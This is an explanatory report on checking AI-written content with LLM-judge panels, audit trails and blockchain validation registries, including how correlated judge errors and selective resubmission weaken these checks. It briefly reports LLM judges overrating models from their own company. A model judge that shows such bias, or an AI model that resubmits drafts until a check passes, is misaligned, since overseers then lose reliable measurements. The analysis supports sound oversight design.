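To see how much information nine overlapping judges carry, treat each judge's error as a number with variance σ². The average of n unrelated errors has a variance of σ²/n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance is larger, at σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number of votes is the number of unrelated judges that would give the same variance:

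effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For Kohli's panel, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli's simulation of nine judges with unrelated errors reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% for judges with unrelated errors. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and the simulation, even when given the correct answers.

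*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote when validators' errors are correlated. If each validator is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.391, the formula gives an accuracy of 82.6% for three validators and 84.2% for nine. If the errors were independent, the figures would be 89.6% and 98.0%.

Panels do better when compared with the average judge. This comparison is fairer than one with the best judge, which Kohli could identify only by using the correct answers. The nine judges averaged about 67.5%, so a buyer who picked one at random could expect it to score 4.5 points lower than the panel. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that panels of three different models showed 37.0% less bias than the average single judge in ratings of sentiment and 34.6% less in ratings of toxicity.

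Some panels also beat their best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge set-ups were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but together outperformed every individual judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by 0.06 points. A panel therefore mainly protects a buyer who can't tell which validator is best, and one with enough labelled examples to identify the best validator may need only that one.

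### Different designs and different evidence

Decision models are a newer kind of validator that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers rather than text. They work differently from LLM judges, so they might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against three LLM judges on material that people had already rated.

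On the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident, the LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were unrelated. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Sending a decision model's uncertain cases to one of these LLM judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, and pooling the verdicts did no better. Decision models could still save a lot of money, since the LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much.

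Part of this overlap may come from the instructions. The human raters had each benchmark's own guidance, while the judges mostly received rubrics that Rao and Callison-Burch had rewritten. If those rubrics left out a convention that the raters followed, every judge would make the same mistake, and a clearer rubric would help more than another judge. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest this explanation but did not test it.

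Adding a validator that gathers different evidence can help more than adding another that reads the same text. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven LLM judges vote on whether AI-written programs were correct, and the majority was right 82.44% of the time. Replacing one vote on the majority side with the result of running about a fifth of the program's tests raised accuracy to 85.62%. Replacing a single vote can change only a 4–3 decision, so the whole gain came from the 16.2% of cases with that split. A similar substitution left the effective number of votes essentially unchanged, so a useful addition does not always increase that measure.

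However, the tests alone were right 87.60% of the time, so adding the panel lowered accuracy. Shu's set-up favoured the tests, because a program counted as correct if it passed the full set, so a partial run could never reject a correct program. Even so, if the airline's rule check finds a wrong fare, it should be able to stop the draft without the support of three LLM judges.

### Combining people and AI

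AI systems may agree with each other more than they agree with people. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), two AI models scored 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. Human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.14 with one another, so some of the difference between AI and human scores is probably noise rather than useful variety.

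Baumann and colleagues also examined the real reviews for ICLR 2026, using detection software to identify the ones AI wrote. For 8,015 papers with at least one AI review and one human review, they measured how well average scores predicted acceptance.

| Scores used | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Human reviews | 0.822 |
| AI reviews | 0.710 |
| All reviews | 0.884 |

The combination did best, but the people who made the decisions could see these reviews. A score can therefore predict a decision by influencing it, even if the score doesn't reflect the paper's quality. The combined average also includes more reviews than either of the others, which reduces noise regardless of who wrote them. A better test would compare four human reviews with two human and two AI reviews, and judge both sets against an outcome the reviewers couldn't influence.

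Research on medical diagnosis comes closer to such a test. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* analysed more than 2,000 written cases and found that mixed groups of doctors and language models were more accurate than individual doctors, single models, and groups of only doctors or only models.

In one small example, AI and human validators made nearly unrelated errors. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of AI models and a majority of experts judged the same 89 management research pitches. The AI models were wrong on 37.1% and the expert majority on 58.4%. Both were wrong on 22.5%, close to the 21.7% expected if their errors were unrelated. At least one side was right on the other 77.5%, but nobody had a rule for telling which side to believe.

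Without such a rule, adding people can make results worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together helped when the person was stronger than the AI and hurt when the AI was stronger. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), averaging the best human's forecasts about business ventures with the best model's brought no improvement, and adding weaker forecasters generally lowered accuracy.

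The difference may depend on whether one validator can overrule another. A weak reviewer who can only add objections may cause false alarms, but she can't reverse another validator's correct objection. The airline's reviewers can release replies that the automated check flagged, and in the earlier example they released 200 of the 400 defective ones.

People on a panel also tend to make the same errors. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), majority votes on cancer diagnoses made without AI help were right 70.5% of the time, compared with 67.8% for individuals and an expected 75.6% for a panel with unrelated errors. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, so their errors overlap less than those of the nine LLM judges.

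### Rules for combining verdicts

An organisation with three validators has to decide how many objections will stop a reply. A "unanimity" rule is ambiguous. It can mean that approval must be unanimous, so any objection stops the reply, or that rejection must be unanimous, so one careless approval releases it.

The next table gives the results for three validators that each catch 80% of defects and stop 10% of sound replies. The last two columns use the earlier overlap formula with a correlation of 0.391.

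| Rule | Catch rate, unrelated errors | False alarm rate, unrelated errors | Catch rate, overlapping errors | False alarm rate, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any objection stops it | 99.2% | 27.1% | 93.3% | 19.2% |
| Two objections stop it | 89.6% | 2.8% | 82.6% | 8.1% |
| Only three objections stop it | 51.2% | 0.1% | 64.1% | 2.7% |

Majority voting improves both rates considerably if the validators' errors are unrelated. When their errors overlap, the airline pays for three validators but gets only slightly better results than it would with one. The any-objection rule still catches many more defects than a single validator does, but its false alarm rate is nearly twice as high.

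Majority voting can miss most bad content when each validator usually approves. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on checking AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models approved more than 96% of the sound feedback but caught less than 25% of the bad feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2%, because the few models that noticed a fault were outvoted. When four objections were enough to reject an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the sound feedback.

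Even that catch rate is poor. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% by itself, though it passed only 83.8% of the sound feedback. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best number, so another organisation can't simply copy it.

About 9.7% of the validators' verdicts were missing or unusable, and such gaps can make rules that look equivalent give different results. "Reject after five objections" and "approve after ten approvals" give the same result when all 14 validators return a usable verdict. When some don't, the first rule fails open, because it treats missing verdicts as approvals, while the second fails closed, because it treats them as objections.

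*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested three inexpensive judges on 1,000 proofs. Under majority voting, 25.6% of the approved proofs were incorrect (the escape rate), and the panel rejected 8.8% of all correct proofs (the false alarm rate). Requiring all three judges to approve lowered the escape rate to 14.5% but raised the false alarm rate to 22.3%.

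When validators return scores, a similar rule is to use the lowest score. *LEXam* (2025) used LLM judges to mark law exam answers and found that the lowest score from several judges was more reliable than any single judge's score.

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, favour the any-objection rule for AI-written database queries, because a wrong query that is approved can corrupt later work unnoticed, while a good query that is rejected only goes to a person. They tested every possible committee of one to six models and found that small committees of strong models could cut false approvals while still passing many good queries. The results depended significantly on which models were on the committee.

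The same reasoning applies to the airline's refund promises, provided it has enough staff to read the extra replies. In Litvak's study, pooling objections also raised the number of planted errors caught from 71 to 93, though nobody counted the false alarms. For low-risk replies about baggage, it might be better to require two objections before staff read a reply.

### What to ask about a validator's model

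A buyer should first ask which model the validator runs on, who developed it, and whether the supplier will announce a change of model. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. The same question matters for blockchain networks in which many validators stake money on their verdicts, because a hundred operators using the same model may be little better than one operator.

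Using validators from different companies does not guarantee that their judgments are independent. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most closely correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

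Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to compare models without knowing how their developers built them. They measured how well two models' answers to the same prompts compress together, after correcting for length and the mix of characters. Models whose answers shared less structure also shared fewer errors on unrelated tests. Under majority voting, panels of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable panels. The gain is modest, but the method needs no labelled examples.

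The most useful figure is the share of the first validator's misses that the second one catches on the buyer's own content. In the opening example, the second validator would catch 80% of those misses if the two validators' errors were unrelated, and about 49% if the errors had a correlation of 0.391. Measuring this share takes many known defects. If the airline has 100 defective replies and its first validator misses 20, it has only those 20 on which to test the second. The airline should also ask how many sound replies only the second validator stops, since its staff will have to read them all.

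## What an audit trail records and what it proves

An airline customer who receives a wrong refund promise may not complain until months later. By then, the airline may have changed its policy page, validator and staff, so it needs a record, made at the time, of why it released the reply. That record helps a court or regulator only if it is detailed enough to reconstruct the decision and the airline couldn't have changed it without detection.

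### What to record

Suppose the validator gives the earlier draft about bereavement fares a score of 0.30. A member of staff then corrects it using the policy page, which still wrongly lists international flights. A full record might look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

| Field | Sample record |
|---|---|
| Item | Reply 48213, to a question about an $800 international ticket |
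| Draft | Full text; hash 7c1e…a94b |
| Generator | Model A, version of 14 October 2026; prompt 31; settings file 8 |
| Validator | Groundedness checker B, version 4.2; prompt 11 |
| Rules | Refund rules, version 17 |
| Sources | Saved copy of the bereavement policy page; hash d20f…6e13 |
| First check | Score 0.30; objections to "$620" and "up to 90 days after you travel" |
| Threshold | 0.90 |
| Status after first check | Sent to review |
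| Reviewer | Employee 17; opened 14:05, finished 14:09 |
| Edits | Price changed to $640; claim deadline corrected; death certificate added |
| Final text | Full text; hash b583…02fc |
| Second check | Score 0.96; no objections |
| Overrides | None |
| Final status | Approved |
| Released | 1 December 2026, 14:10 UTC |

The record needs the draft, which shows what the generator got wrong, and the final text, which shows what the customer read. It needs the full texts as well as their hashes, because a hash can confirm that a text is the right one but can't be used to recover it. It also needs the settings, because the same service can give the same reply different scores under different settings, as AWS's grounding check can in its two tiers.

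The saved copy of the policy page may be the most useful field. The final text still says that the fare covers international flights. If the record held only a link, an auditor would follow it to the corrected page and conclude that employee 17 had missed an obvious contradiction. The saved copy shows that she was working from an outdated page, so the airline should look at how it maintains its policies.

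If she had released the reply despite the validator's objection, the override field would need to give her reason. Timeouts and failed checks belong in the record too.

### Chained hashes

Anyone who can edit an ordinary database can change the first score from 0.30 to 0.93 and leave no trace. A hash chain makes such a change detectable by including the hash of each entry in the next one.

Real systems hash the whole entry. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that each entry is a single number and that its hash is the last two digits of

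7 × previous hash + number.

The chain starts from an agreed value of 11.

| Entry | Number | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First score (0.30) | 30 | 11 | 07 |
| 2. Corrected price ($640) | 640 | 07 | 89 |
| 3. Second score (0.96) | 96 | 89 | 19 |

Suppose someone now changes the first score to 0.93 to hide that the draft failed. The hash of entry 1 becomes 70, because 7 × 11 + 93 = 170. Entry 2 still contains the old hash, 07, which no longer matches, so an auditor can see where the chain breaks.

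A more careful forger would also recalculate the hashes of the later entries. Entry 2 would then have a hash of 30 and entry 3 a hash of 06, so the chain would be consistent again, but it would end in 06 instead of 19. Anyone who had kept a copy of the original final hash would know that something had changed, though not which entry. A chain therefore gives little protection if the airline holds the only copy.

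The two-digit hash is far too weak for real use. It would stay the same if $640 were changed to $740, because both numbers end in the same two digits. SHA-256, a common standard, has about 10^77 possible values, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two texts with the same value.

### Digital signatures

A hash chain doesn't show who wrote an entry. To show that, the author adds a digital signature, created with a private key that only the author holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key signed exactly this text.

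If the validator signs its result before returning it, the airline can't change the score without invalidating the signature. The airline's signature on its own log protects only against changes by outsiders, because the airline can alter an entry and sign it again.

Some suppliers sell signed results. AgentOracle's *How to add claim verification to your AI content approval workflow* advertises a verdict, a score between 0 and 1, and a signed receipt of what the service checked, when, and against which sources. The price is 2 to 10 cents per claim. AgentOracle says third parties can verify a receipt without trusting the company. This is true of the receipt's origin and wording, but any company that holds the signing key could sign a result for a check it never made, so the customer still has to trust the supplier to do the work. AgentOracle also says its receipts would remain valid if it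 disappeared. A customer relying on this should save the public key, because AgentOracle publishes it on its own website.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching signed records to media files. Each record, called a manifest, can show which tool made the file and what edits followed, and a hash ties it to the file's content. The standard suits an image or a PDF report better than a chat reply, because copying the reply's text into another window does not copy the manifest.

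### Trusted timestamps

A signature doesn't prove when the signer created it, because the signer can set a computer's clock to any date. A timestamping service solves this by adding the time from its own clock to a hash of the record and signing the two together. The service receives only the hash, not the record.

A timestamp proves that the record existed by that time. If a customer sues in December, an airline can't invent an approval then and give it a March timestamp. But it could run a check in March and timestamp the record in June, so the timestamp is only the latest possible date for the check. Timestamping each entry as soon as the software creates it keeps the gap between the check and the timestamp small.

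### Public append-only logs

Even with timestamps, the airline could keep two versions of its log and show one to the regulator and the other to the court. Public append-only logs address this by letting many people check the same list. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes such logs for the certificates that identify websites. Anyone can look for suspicious certificates and audit the logs. The plan is for browsers and other programs to eventually refuse unlogged certificates, which would effectively force issuers to log every certificate they issue.

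These logs use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. A log with eight entries hashes each one, then combines the eight hashes into four, the four into two and the two into one, called the root. To prove that entry 8 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: the hash of entry 7, the combined hash of entries 5 and 6, and the combined hash of entries 1 to 4. An auditor combines them with the hash of entry 8 and checks that the result matches the root. A log of 10,000 entries needs at most 14 hashes per proof. The same structure can prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

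The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a more general design in June 2026. It comes from Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. Applied to the airline, it would work as follows:

1. The validator signs a statement about the reply and the airline sends it to the log's operator.
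2. The operator verifies the signature and applies its admission rules, which it must also publish in the log.
3. The operator adds the statement to the log and records the time.
4. The operator returns a signed receipt, which anyone with its public key can check without going online.

Birkholz and colleagues wrote the standard for software supply chains, and their examples of statements include release approvals. They say the standard can also apply to other supply chains. An organisation can register the same statement with several independent operators, so it doesn't have to rely on one. Some validation services use a blockchain as the public log.

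### A genuine record of a wrong answer

A record with valid hashes, signatures, timestamps and receipts proves that someone logged a check and that nobody has altered the entry since, but not that the check was careful or its result right. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can make false statements, deliberately or by mistake, and that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". The sample record could pass every test in this section even though the customer was wrongly told that the bereavement fare covers international flights.

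Likewise, the reviewer's entry shows that someone using employee 17's account approved the text, but not that she read the policy page. The times can reveal some careless reviews. Four minutes is consistent with careful reading, but four seconds would be strong evidence against it.

A log also can't contain checks that nobody submitted. Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers can refuse to register statements, or can submit only some of them. An airline could resubmit a defective draft until an LLM judge approved it, and log only the approval.

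The airline can make selective logging harder by registering the draft's hash and the customer's request number before the check begins. An attempt without a result would then stand out, as would five slightly different drafts for one request. The publishing software should also refuse any text without a receipt, following Birkholz and colleagues' advice not to accept statements without one.

Nobody can delete an outdated approval from the log, so the airline has to add a new entry that withdraws it. The old receipt will still verify, and an auditor who sees only that receipt could think the approval is still in force, so the auditor has to search the log for later entries about the same reply.

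### Running the check again

An auditor who doubts the score of 0.96 may want to repeat the check. A rule check is easy to repeat if the airline has kept the code, but a check by an LLM judge on a hosted service is much harder. The supplier may have withdrawn the model, replaced it under the same name or edited its instructions. Even an unchanged model can give a different answer, since it usually chooses its words partly at random.

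*SerenAI* (Babayev, Sinitsa and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system intended for legal work, recommends recording a hash of the model, a manifest of the data, the seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices), the prompts and the version of the verifier, so that results can be reproduced. A company that runs its own model can save all of these, but a customer of a hosted service usually can't calculate the model's hash because it never receives the model file.

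AgentOracle describes its audit trail as "replayable". A signed receipt is valuable because it preserves the old answer, but it doesn't let anyone produce that answer again. Repeating a check against outside sources also requires copies of those sources as they were at the time of the original check.

When an auditor can't repeat a check exactly, they can still run it many times on the current model. Suppose the audit trail records a score of 0.96 for the final text. If 20 new runs score the text between 0.93 and 0.98, the recorded score is plausible. If all 20 score it below 0.40, someone may have falsified the record, or the model may have changed.

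To tell whether the record is suspect or the model has changed, the airline could keep a few hundred reference texts with the scores they received at the time. If the current model still gives most of them their old scores but rejects the disputed reply, the record looks suspicious. If the reference scores have shifted too, the supplier has probably changed the model. This test takes little effort, but the airline has to save the texts and scores before the dispute.

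Even a successful repeat wouldn't show that the reply was true, since the validator may have relied on the same outdated page both times.

### Approvals that vanish on publication

Some approval software doesn't keep a record of approvals. Adobe's GenStudio for Performance Marketing uses AI to produce marketing material and sends drafts to designated approvers, who may include lawyers. According to Adobe's documentation as of January 2026, a draft's ID expires once the draft is approved and published, and GenStudio does not save the draft's comments or approval statuses. Adobe may have changed this since, so it is worth checking the current terms before relying on GenStudio for records.

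Some evidence would survive on those terms. Every designated approver has to approve an item before anyone can publish it, so publication suggests that they all did. GenStudio also emails approvers and editors about decisions, but those emails link to the draft, and the link stops working on publication. If a lawyer had asked for a claim to be removed and later dropped her objection, the company might have no record of the objection or of why she dropped it.

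This may be acceptable for choosing a banner's colour, but it is a poor basis for making claims about a product, or for omitting the EU's AI label because a person reviewed the text. Customers who do either should export the comments and approvals before they publish.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include certain systems for hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, so an airline's refund chatbot would not normally count. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. For most such systems, the Act states the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks, but doesn't list the fields they must contain.

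*Article 19* of the Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Organisations that use these systems have a similar duty. Financial institutions that provide high-risk systems keep the logs with the documentation required by financial services law.

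These duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, which also moved the date for machine-readable marks, postponed them from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices. A company that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The amendment itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

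AgentOracle advertises its receipts as a replacement for manual record-keeping under Article 26, which covers organisations that use high-risk systems. Most marketing copy would not fall under that article, even after the new dates.

Six months is also short for a legal dispute. The tribunal decided Jake Moffatt's case in 2024, more than a year after he consulted Air Canada's chatbot. A company that deleted its logs after the legal minimum period could have none left to show a court.

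### Records of approvals at US securities firms

A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, reproduced in FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025), already requires US broker-dealers to keep approvals. These firms, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, must keep the communications they send and receive that relate to their "business as such", along with any approvals, for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. A firm that approved its advertisements in GenStudio on the January terms would have to save the approvals somewhere else.

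Before 2023, broker-dealers had to store electronic records in a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains the alternative that took effect that January. A firm can now use an ordinary system if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The trail must also allow the firm to re-create the original record.

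This audit trail is narrower than the one in the sample record. It shows what happened to a stored document, but the rule doesn't require validation scores, thresholds or model versions, and it may not cover every draft. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the requirement applies to the firm's daily record of trades but not to the interim versions created as trades come in during the day. The same reasoning might exempt a chatbot's discarded drafts. But a draft that staff send to a principal for approval could be an internal communication, which the firm has to keep.

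Two other parts of the rule would help an auditor of AI-written content. Firms must keep each version of their compliance manuals until three years after they stop using it, so an auditor can find out which policies applied on a given day. Firms also run reports to spot unusual activity in customer accounts, and the rule lets them reproduce these reports on request instead of storing them. If the software has changed, the firm must explain each change that affected the report. If it can't reproduce the report, it must provide a record of the parameters it originally used. These requirements for reproducing reports don't cover AI validators, but they would be a sensible minimum for them.

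The SEC may narrow the range of communications that firms must keep. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC had two record-keeping proposals on its October agenda, one of which would clarify or remove the "business as such" test.

### Privacy and the duty to delete

A complete record of the airline's reply includes a customer's question about a death in her family. It also shows how long employee 17's work took. Both are personal data, and EU privacy law requires organisations to keep such data no longer than they need it. People can also ask an organisation to delete their data, but it can refuse if, for example, EU or national law requires it to keep the data or it needs the data for a legal claim. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

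An append-only log makes deletion difficult by design. The usual solution is to put only a hash of the text in the log and keep the text itself in a separate database. Birkholz and colleagues allow this for statements that are too large or too sensitive to send to the log's operator. If the airline later deletes the text, the chain stays intact because the hash is still in the log.

But a hash doesn't always hide what it came from. If the airline hashed a six-digit customer number by itself, a computer could quickly try all million possibilities and find the match. To prevent this, the airline can add a long random number to the text before hashing it, store that number with the text and delete both together. Birkholz and colleagues note that comparing a log with related databases can still reveal the order in which an organisation created and signed items, even when the log holds only hashes.

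Deleting the text and the random number also weakens the evidence, because the log then proves only that some unknown text was approved. A customer who saved the reply couldn't show that her copy matched the log unless the airline had also given her the random number.

The airline can reduce the conflict by setting a different retention period for each field. The policy page, the rules, the threshold and the software versions contain no information about the customer, so the airline can keep them for years. It needs to delete her name and question sooner, perhaps once the deadline for a legal claim has passed.

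## Validation recorded on a blockchain

A public blockchain can serve as the shared log for validation results, which smart contracts can read and act on. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft Ethereum standard that would do this for AI agents, so that agents from different organisations could do business without already trusting each other.

The standard describes three registries, each a smart contract. The Identity Registry gives every agent a number and an owner. The Reputation Registry collects ratings from clients. The Validation Registry, the least finished of the three, records the results of checks by named validators, so it is the closest to a release gate.

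### One report's path through the registry

Suppose the airline buys a report on its rivals' bereavement fares from a research company, whose AI agent is number 42 in the Identity Registry. The agent read an outdated page and wrote in the report that one rival's fare covers international flights.

| Step | Who acts | What they send or read |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Research company | The validator's address, agent number 42, a link to a file and the file's hash |
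| Check | Validator | Downloads the file, compares it with the hash and examines the report |
| Response | Validator | The same hash, the number 92, a link to its findings, a hash of the findings and the tag "accuracy" |
| Reading | Anyone | The validator's address, the agent's number, the 92, the tag and the time of the last update |

The file, which stays off the blockchain, contains the report and whatever the validator needs to check it, such as the agent's instructions and sources. According to the specification on Ethereum's standards site, only the agent's owner or an authorised operator can make the request, and only the named validator can respond. The response must include a whole number from 0 to 100, but the findings and the tag are optional.

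The version on Ethereum's site lets the owner omit the request hash if the link itself identifies the file's exact content, but a newer reference implementation, *trustless agents erc ri*, requires it.

The contract doesn't check the file's contents, so it can't confirm that the validator saw the same report that the airline later received. The research company could have submitted a shorter or more careful draft for validation. To rule this out, the airline has to get the file, confirm that its hash matches the one on the blockchain and compare the report inside with its own copy.

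### Whether the registry is in use

*ERC-8004 Validation Registry* (2026), by the blockchain infrastructure company Quicknode, describes an index of validators that have answered requests, with their response times and recent scores. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), updated a day later, marks the registry as pending on every main network it lists and gives addresses only on four test networks, which developers use for trials. Any validations in the index are therefore presumably tests, rather than evidence that organisations already rely on the registry.

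The first page also wrongly states that anyone can request a validation. The specification restricts requests to the agent's owner and operators.

Other evidence is consistent with the list of contracts. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed main-network deployment of the Validation Registry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain or Base by 13 May 2026. In July, 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had deployed ERC-8004 on its own main network, but only the Identity and Reputation registries. It described the standard as still a draft.

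Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a copy of the contracts adapted for the Filecoin blockchain, includes a validation contract. Its documentation says that this part of the standard is still under discussion with developers of secure hardware and will change, and it lists no address for a working copy. As of July, nobody had confirmed a launch of the registry on a main network, though someone may have launched it since.

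### What a recorded score leaves open

The research company chooses the validator for its own report, as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. The airline can't make the request itself, but it can require the research company in its purchase contract to name a particular validator, and then confirm on the blockchain that this validator responded.

The registry makes it harder to try several validators in search of a favorable result. Anyone can list all the requests made for agent 42, so requests to three validators would be visible. The research company could get around this by asking validators for informal opinions first, or by registering the same agent under a second number.

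A validator can also leave a request unanswered. Quicknode notes that the contract has no time limit, so the request stays open. A validator that finds a serious error in a paying client's report might prefer not to respond rather than publish a score of 15. The airline should therefore ask why an old request is unanswered rather than assume a technical fault.

The number a validator posts has no fixed meaning. One developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread runs a validator that judges whether a proposed action, such as a trade, is sound. In the developer's example, the verdict is "caution" with a confidence of 0.78, and the validator posts 78. A buyer who read 78 as a fairly good mark would miss the warning. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), a separate standard for checking agents, uses a risk score from 0 to 100. A high risk score normally indicates more danger, so copying one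 unchanged into the Validation Registry could make a dangerous agent look excellent.

A validator can respond to the same request more than once. This is useful when the rival airline changes its fares, because the validator can lower its score without waiting for a new request. But a validator could also raise a score after the client complains. The blockchain keeps every response in its event history, but the contract's status function returns only the latest one, so software that reads only the status would receive today's score of 92 and not last week's 40.

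The contract can return the average of an agent's validation responses, which can hide even more because the filters for validator and tag are optional. If agent 42 has nine scores of 100 for running the correct software and one score of 10 for accuracy, its average is 91. Filtering by tag would help if everyone used tags the same way, but the standard lets developers choose them. Xiong and colleagues found 19 ratings with the tag "review" in the Reputation Registry on Ethereum. The ratings had a median of 4 and a mean of 36.5 because some reviewers marked out of 5 and others out of 100.

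An agent's scores also stay with its number, even if the agent changes. The number is a transferable token, so a company could buy an agent with a good record, connect it to a cheaper model and keep the old scores.

### Nothing has to wait for the answer

ERC-8004 records a score but does not apply a threshold or hold back a text, so the research company could send its report to the airline before the validator has reviewed it.

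*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes another contract, which holds the client's money until an evaluator marks the job as complete. Only the evaluator can do this, and the client gets a refund if the job expires first. This would protect the airline's money, but the report could still be published. To prevent that, the airline's own software has to look up the score and refuse to publish without it.

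Escrow (money held by a third party until a condition is met) can also fail open. One contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion listed several conditions for releasing the money, such as a group vote or a second run by a trusted party. Another option pays the seller after a set time unless the buyer objects. This works for defects the buyer can see, but an airline that trusts the report's claim about international flights has no reason to object before the deadline.

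de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, criticise ERC-8004 for specifying neither how a validator should work nor what its result must satisfy. They promote their own protocol, under which the buyer and seller agree in advance what counts as a finished job and which kinds of evidence are strong enough to release money. The agent's own assurance that it checked its sources might not qualify. They call the resulting guarantee "soundness", but it concerns the type of evidence rather than the truth of the verdict. A signed report from a human fact-checker could meet the agreed standard and still repeat the outdated fare.

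### What proofs of computation establish

Many of the validators that ERC-8004's designers had in mind check that a computer did what its operator said it did, and do not judge content.

| Method | What a score of 100 would mean | What the buyer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the job | The same inputs gave the same output | That someone honest re-ran it |
| Cryptographic proof | A particular model produced this output from these inputs | The proof method and the software that checks it |
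| Hardware attestation | A particular program ran on a protected chip | The chip's maker and its security |
| Judge of the content | The judge found the report acceptable | The judge's competence and honesty |

Re-running a job to check it works best when the job has only one correct result. A language model's report can differ on a second run even if nobody cheated, unless the validator uses the same model, settings and random seed, and sometimes the same type of hardware.

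AgentChain, a project described in the *ERC-8004* discussion, re-runs as little of a computation as possible. A worker deposits money and submits a result, which anyone can dispute within a challenge period of at least 24 hours. If someone does, the two sides narrow their disagreement in rounds, each time dividing the disputed stretch of the computation into eight parts and finding the first part where their accounts differ. Since 8^11 is about 8.6 billion, 11 rounds are enough to reduce four billion steps to one. The system checks that step, and the loser forfeits its deposit. AgentChain then posts 100 if the worker was right and 0 if not. Its link to ERC-8004 ran on a test network when the developers described it.

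A cryptographic proof removes the need to run the job a second time. The operator produces a short mathematical proof, which anyone can check much faster than they could repeat the job. For AI models, this technique is often called zkML (zero-knowledge machine learning) because the proof can keep some of the data secret.

Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor. The processor signs a statement identifying the program that ran there. Marlin, which offers such hardware, accurately describes the result as "proof of execution". A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion reports that checking these statements on a blockchain can easily exceed its computation limit, and recommends checking them in batches off the blockchain. The smart contract would then depend on whoever checked them, or on a further proof.

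The first three methods could all give agent 42's report a score of 100, because the agent ran the stated model on the stated sources and produced exactly this report. The report is still wrong about international flights because one of those sources was out of date. A valid proof of computation can also accompany a set of dangerous instructions. Only a check of the content could find either problem.

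Computation proofs could be more useful for content if the validator had to supply them instead of the generator. A supplier would find it much harder to sign a result for a check it never made if it needed an attestation that a particular judge model had processed the report with particular instructions. The attestation would also show which version of the judge produced the score of 92. The airline would still have to find out how many errors that judge catches.

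### Fake reviewers in the Reputation Registry

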